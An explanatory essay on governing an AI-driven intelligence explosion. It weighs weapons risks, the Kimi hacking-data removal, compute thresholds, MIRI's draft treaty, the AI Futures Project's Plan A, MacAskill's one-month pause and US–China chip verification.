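MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their list of dangers includes new biological weapons, swarms of drones, nanotechnology and "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, with scientists discovering nuclear fission in mid-1926 and testing an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

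The UN listed four kinds of weapons of mass destruction in 1948, and nearly eight decades of research have not added a widely accepted fifth. But it would be unwise to assume that the list is complete, since a person in 1925 could not have described the atomic bomb in any useful detail. If new kinds appeared at random about once a century, a century's worth of research would have a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − *e*^−1), compared with 18% if they appeared once in 500 years. The historical record is too short to choose between these rates.

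Some of the technologies on the list would also be very useful. Chan and colleagues name large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. A government that forbade the research in advance would give up its benefits too.

Current models offer only limited support for this claim. The scientists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it weak at producing new ideas and poor at strategic judgement. When some of Anthropic's science fellows used it to try to design a new or enhanced biological agent, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. These weaknesses may not last. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can already run some biological design software by themselves, which lets experts try far more designs than before. An expert who supplies the judgement and leaves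 the searching to AI could achieve something neither could alone.

### Why defence could lag in biology

Because a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine does not, an outbreak can grow enormously before defenders have enough doses. If officials discover an outbreak at 100 cases and the total doubles every five days, it will reach about 100,000 cases after 50 days and more than 100 million after 100 days unless something slows the spread.

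Faster design would do little to close this gap. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days after publication. If AI had made the design instantly, the wait would have been less than 1% shorter. Testing, manufacturing and regulatory decisions took up nearly all of that time.

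Governments could shorten some of those delays without new science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Factories could also be prepared in advance, and trials could begin sooner. But a trial still has to run long enough to show whether vaccinated people stay healthy.

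Other defences, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection, work against many diseases, so people can prepare them before an attack without knowing which pathogen will appear. In the example above, if these measures lengthened the doubling time from five days to ten, about 100,000 people would have caught the disease after 100 days, a thousandth as many as without them. Attackers therefore have the advantage in biology mainly when defenders wait for an attack before preparing.

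The attacker's advantage is also smaller with chemical weapons, which do not reproduce, so an attacker needs more material to harm more people. In cyberspace, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. But defence also depends on people installing fixes, and maintainers' backlog of AI-found flaws suggests that it may lag.

A contagious weapon may kill the attacker's own people, which deters states more than it deters a small group that wants to kill indiscriminately. This is one reason proponents worry so much about private access.

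### Materials, practical skill and testing

Knowledge is only part of what a weapon requires. The general principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, but very few states have built one, largely because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and a chatbot cannot supply them. Similar problems arise with other weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had wealth, trained scientists and its own facilities. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

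An expert adviser available at all hours might have helped Aum avoid some mistakes. But advice is less useful when the obstacle is a missing material, clumsy technique or a sample that must grow for days before anyone knows whether it is sound. If a scarce material gave one step in the five-step example only a 1% chance of success, raising the other four to 90% each would leave the whole project with a chance of about 0.7%.

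A software intelligence explosion would ease some of these limits more than others. The resulting models would probably correct many of the errors that held back the AI group in the laboratory trial, including the wrong sequences and materials. They could also watch a beginner through a camera and point out mistakes, which would reduce the problem of practical skill but not eliminate it.

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill much further. OpenAI has already tested AI on improving a standard method in molecular biology, and GovAI expects that machines may eventually do the physical work as well. A person would then need access to the machines instead. Many of these laboratories are businesses that take orders, so their owners could check what each customer wanted to make, but a state with its own automated laboratory would not face that check.

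Physical testing would be the hardest limit to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Weapons research divides the same way. New malware may take seconds to test, but computer models cannot reliably show how a new pathogen behaves in people. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies may have to wait for supply chains of specialised materials. An industrial explosion, in which robots rapidly built laboratories and factories, could shorten those waits, but it would probably come later and would benefit states and large companies long before it helped a small group.

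So there may be a period when dangerous designs are easy to obtain but the means to make them are still scarce. Checks on materials and laboratories would be more valuable then than they are today, because many people who now fail for lack of knowledge would have that knowledge. Governments would need those checks in place before the intelligence explosion began, since passing a law and inspecting suppliers could take longer than the explosion.

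## Whether a restriction could be defined and enforced

A law against AI that automates AI research has to separate that ability from ordinary programming, and the two overlap heavily. An agent that can find a fault in a bank's payment software can probably find one in the code that trains an AI model. Running experiments, reading logs and making code run faster are everyday work at software companies. The Sanders–Casar bill and Casar's narrower proposal both have this problem.

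Compute is much easier to measure than ability, so most proposals set a limit in FLOP. But the same limit applies to a model that predicts the weather and one that designs its own successor.

### MacAskill's two-part test

MacAskill would use both measures together. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026), he proposed that an international project should have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a high compute threshold and aim at certain capabilities. These are the ability to "meaningfully automate" machine learning research or chip design, and the ability to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. A company could therefore train a very large model to screen for cancer, and a student could use a laptop to try to automate machine learning research.

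A government could apply the test by requiring companies to get permission for every training run above the threshold. It would grant permission to trusted companies that accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Or it could require no permission and outlaw large models that meaningfully improve that automation. MacAskill considers the permission system more restrictive and the ban riskier. Under the ban, a company might learn that it had broken the law only after training, when someone could already steal the weights.

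Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so MacAskill thinks close supervision is feasible. Auditors could test a model at regular intervals during training, and the international project could place supervisors inside the company. Offenders could go to jail or lose the right to train models.

MacAskill admits that nobody can specify exactly which abilities the law would ban, but points out that the law can't list every form of fraud either. The comparison holds for vagueness. Courts infer a fraudster's intentions from emails and accounts, and auditors could infer a developer's from its training data and internal plans. A company that trained a model on thousands of machine learning research problems would find it hard to deny its aim. Fraud differs, though, in that it usually has a victim who complains, and a court can still punish it years later. A developer could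 also truthfully say it only wanted the best possible programming model, and that the research ability came with it. One reader of the proposal asked MacAskill how he would draw the line, and that is still the main difficulty.

He concedes that the test might miss a dangerous ability, and that others might retrain a permitted model to give it a prohibited ability. He would accept slightly more danger in exchange for AI that helps governments to forecast, analyse policy and negotiate. He also expects companies to make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research, which seems optimistic while programming is one of their main products.

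### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried to remove one dangerous ability, hacking, from a useful model. It took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes growing fears of AI-powered hacking at the time. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

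| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points when it included the cyberattack material. Leaving that material out reduced the gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement probably came from general training in programming.

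The cut was still worth making, because the released model fails twice as many tasks as the other version but remains very good at ordinary work. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But a hacker who wants a more capable open-weight model can download DeepSeek's, so one company's restraint achieves little unless its competitors follow.

Removing training data is only one method, and stronger ones might work better. They would be harder to apply to AI research than to hacking, though. A developer can at least recognise a collection of cyberattacks and leave it out, but many paying customers need the model to know what is in the code and textbooks that teach it machine learning.

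A limit also has to cover post-training. A law that counted only the first stage of training would have missed the rise in Kimi's hacking score from 33.3% to 81%. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a substantial increase in compute for that stage.

### MIRI's draft treaty

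MIRI would avoid the problem of separating abilities by stopping nearly all large-scale training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published its draft treaty in November 2025. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose these limits instead:

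| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is less than a hundredth of what the largest runs of 2025 probably used. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, used about three times the limit. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it, and people could continue to use them.

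To train a model between the two main limits, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval for the run from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could exempt some work, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, from the upper limit.

The treaty also covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such groups, bring them into declared facilities and register them. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to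 perform 10^24.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy chips or the machines that make them.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. If the technical body banned such research outright, nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They call restrictions on research "normally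 a bad idea", but see no other way to stop advances that need no extra chips. Monitoring a few thousand people will become less effective as AI does more of the research.

Countries that suspected a violation would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and a great power would be even harder to deter.

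The draft's rules for surprise inspections are also weak. A suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed unanimously. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, and could impose sanctions or attack without an inspection if its spies found credible evidence. Removing a country's veto over inspections of its own sites would make inspections much more useful, but would also make the treaty harder to sign.

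### What inspectors could see

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether the other side is complying. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is well inside the difficult range, so enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records and whistleblowers.

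At a declared site, inspectors have to distinguish training a model from running one. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that run it, so inspectors could fit slow network cables that allow use but prevent training. They could also measure power and heat, or rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use. Chips that could report reliably on their own activity would help, but Scher and colleagues expect the best versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site whenever the chips were on.

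One of the treaty's assumptions has become less plausible. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so monitoring training was enough. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Models could therefore be searching for better algorithms even in a data centre that did no training. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would also require controls on how people use models. Inspectors would then need to know what users were asking the models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

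### How a compute limit wears out

Better algorithms let developers build the same system with less compute, so a fixed limit gradually stops working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years and would fall below MIRI's upper limit a few months later. After six years, it would need about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and 16 H100s, which nobody would have to register, could train it in about 100 days.

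The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the required compute halves every 5 to 14 months, a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Tadepalli's more recent estimate, based mainly on the cost of running models, is about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse counted another threefold gain from post-training, which would bring the total to about ninefold. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

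| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after four years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 years |

A restriction would itself change how quickly efficiency improves. The retraining of old designs suggests that most past gains came from changes that mainly help large models. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once nobody could test ideas on large models, and a small hidden cluster would benefit least. AI that does research could instead speed up the improvement. A single discovery could also use up much of the safety margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years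 of ordinary progress.

Governments can lower a limit on compute as algorithms improve, and MIRI's treaty would let the head of its technical body do so for 30 days in an emergency. But each reduction subjects more computers to inspection, eventually including ordinary consumer machines, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor. The treaty therefore relies on its ban on research to keep the compute limit effective.

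### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would let development continue under joint American and Chinese control. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends this "Plan A" rather than forecasting it, and presents it as a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Existing companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise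 together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, and AI systems in guarded data centres would spend years on alignment research.

The plan also makes it harder for a country to gain by leaving the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that would let each country shut down the other's new data centres. Some centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

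The missing 1.5% could still be a large amount of compute. If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s and hid 30,000 of them, the hidden chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days at half their top speed. MIRI would find this alarming whichever country did it. The AI Futures Project is more concerned with whether a secret project could overtake the open ones, and calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

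That calculation depends on slow progress in algorithms, yet Plan A would make AI research completely public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness as a way to learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Openness would also give companies less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. However, a secret project could read everything the open ones published. The plan tries to limit this by steering companies towards progress from more compute or from methods that are hard to copy. Critics who fear a sudden breakthrough in algorithms would rather restrict publication, as MIRI would.

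Alexander thinks an agreement would probably collapse if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the two countries to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two, above all by working on alignment. His doubt about long agreements is a fair objection to MIRI's treaty, which might have to last for decades. But if the agreement collapsed before alignment was solved, Plan A would already have brought the world's AI much closer to superintelligence.

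### A one-month pause and convention

MacAskill has also proposed a much smaller step, in which the United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks and economic data to decide when that point had come. During the month, delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and other urgent problems. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates, although the United States would probably have the final say.

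| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 | One month, unless extended |
| Stronger models | Banned | Allowed up to a rising limit | Paused |
| AI research | Partly banned | Public | For delegates to decide |
| Time to set up | 120 days to register chips | One to two years for monitoring technology | A promise made in advance |

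One month is short enough for a country with a modest lead to accept, and politicians may find it easier to act once the danger is close. MacAskill admits that the plan works best if an explosion takes months or a few years. If it took weeks, the delegates might arrive too late.

Agreeing on when to start the pause could be as difficult as carrying it out. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, while Google DeepMind had reported a steady pace in October. An expert panel might have disagreed about whether the pause should start. A month is also too short to build a system for checking chips, so countries would have to prepare one beforehand or trust one another.

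### Weights spread faster than chips

A restriction on the leading companies would gain little time if others are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The best unreleased models are further ahead.

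If American companies stopped development, open-weight developers might match today's best public models by about March 2027. Surpassing those models could take them longer than their current lag suggests, because matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, an American halt would slow Moonshot too. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to US export controls, which suggests that chip controls can be evaded.

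Open weights that have already been released cannot be recalled, but building a stronger model still takes a great many chips, which very few companies can make. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the memory. A government can therefore restrict new training much more easily than the use of existing models.

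China's growing chip industry weakens any restriction that the United States imposes alone. It matters less to a joint agreement, because China would then be policing its own factories, but such an agreement would eventually have to include other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up.

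### Whether the United States and China would agree

The US and Chinese governments already worry about some of the same dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security policy centre in Geneva, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. In May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. A Chinese technical framework and a draft bill in Congress single out models near 10^26 FLOP for closer scrutiny.

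However, keeping AI from terrorists requires little sacrifice from either government, while a limit on training would restrict both. In a June executive order, President Trump asked companies to give the government early access to new models voluntarily and rejected compulsory licences. His administration is therefore unlikely to let Chinese inspectors approve American training runs. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

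Because China is behind, it might gain more from an agreement than the United States would. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit China, but the United States has a reason to refuse one because it is ahead. To agree, American leaders would have to believe that winning the race was dangerous even for the winner, or that their lead was about to disappear.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in an agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Each side would also have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, who might be spies. These are serious objections to calling Plan A "trustless", but they apply to nuclear arms control too. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades preparing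 for nuclear war with each other, yet they inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty that lasted more than 30 years.

A frightening accident could quickly change both governments' minds, as it does in Alexander's scenario, but the practical work would take longer. Even by the plans' own estimates, registering the chips would take four months and preparing the monitoring technology one or two years. Governments that waited for an accident before starting might therefore reach an agreement they couldn't verify. They could begin tracking chips and testing the equipment now, without first agreeing on what to ban.
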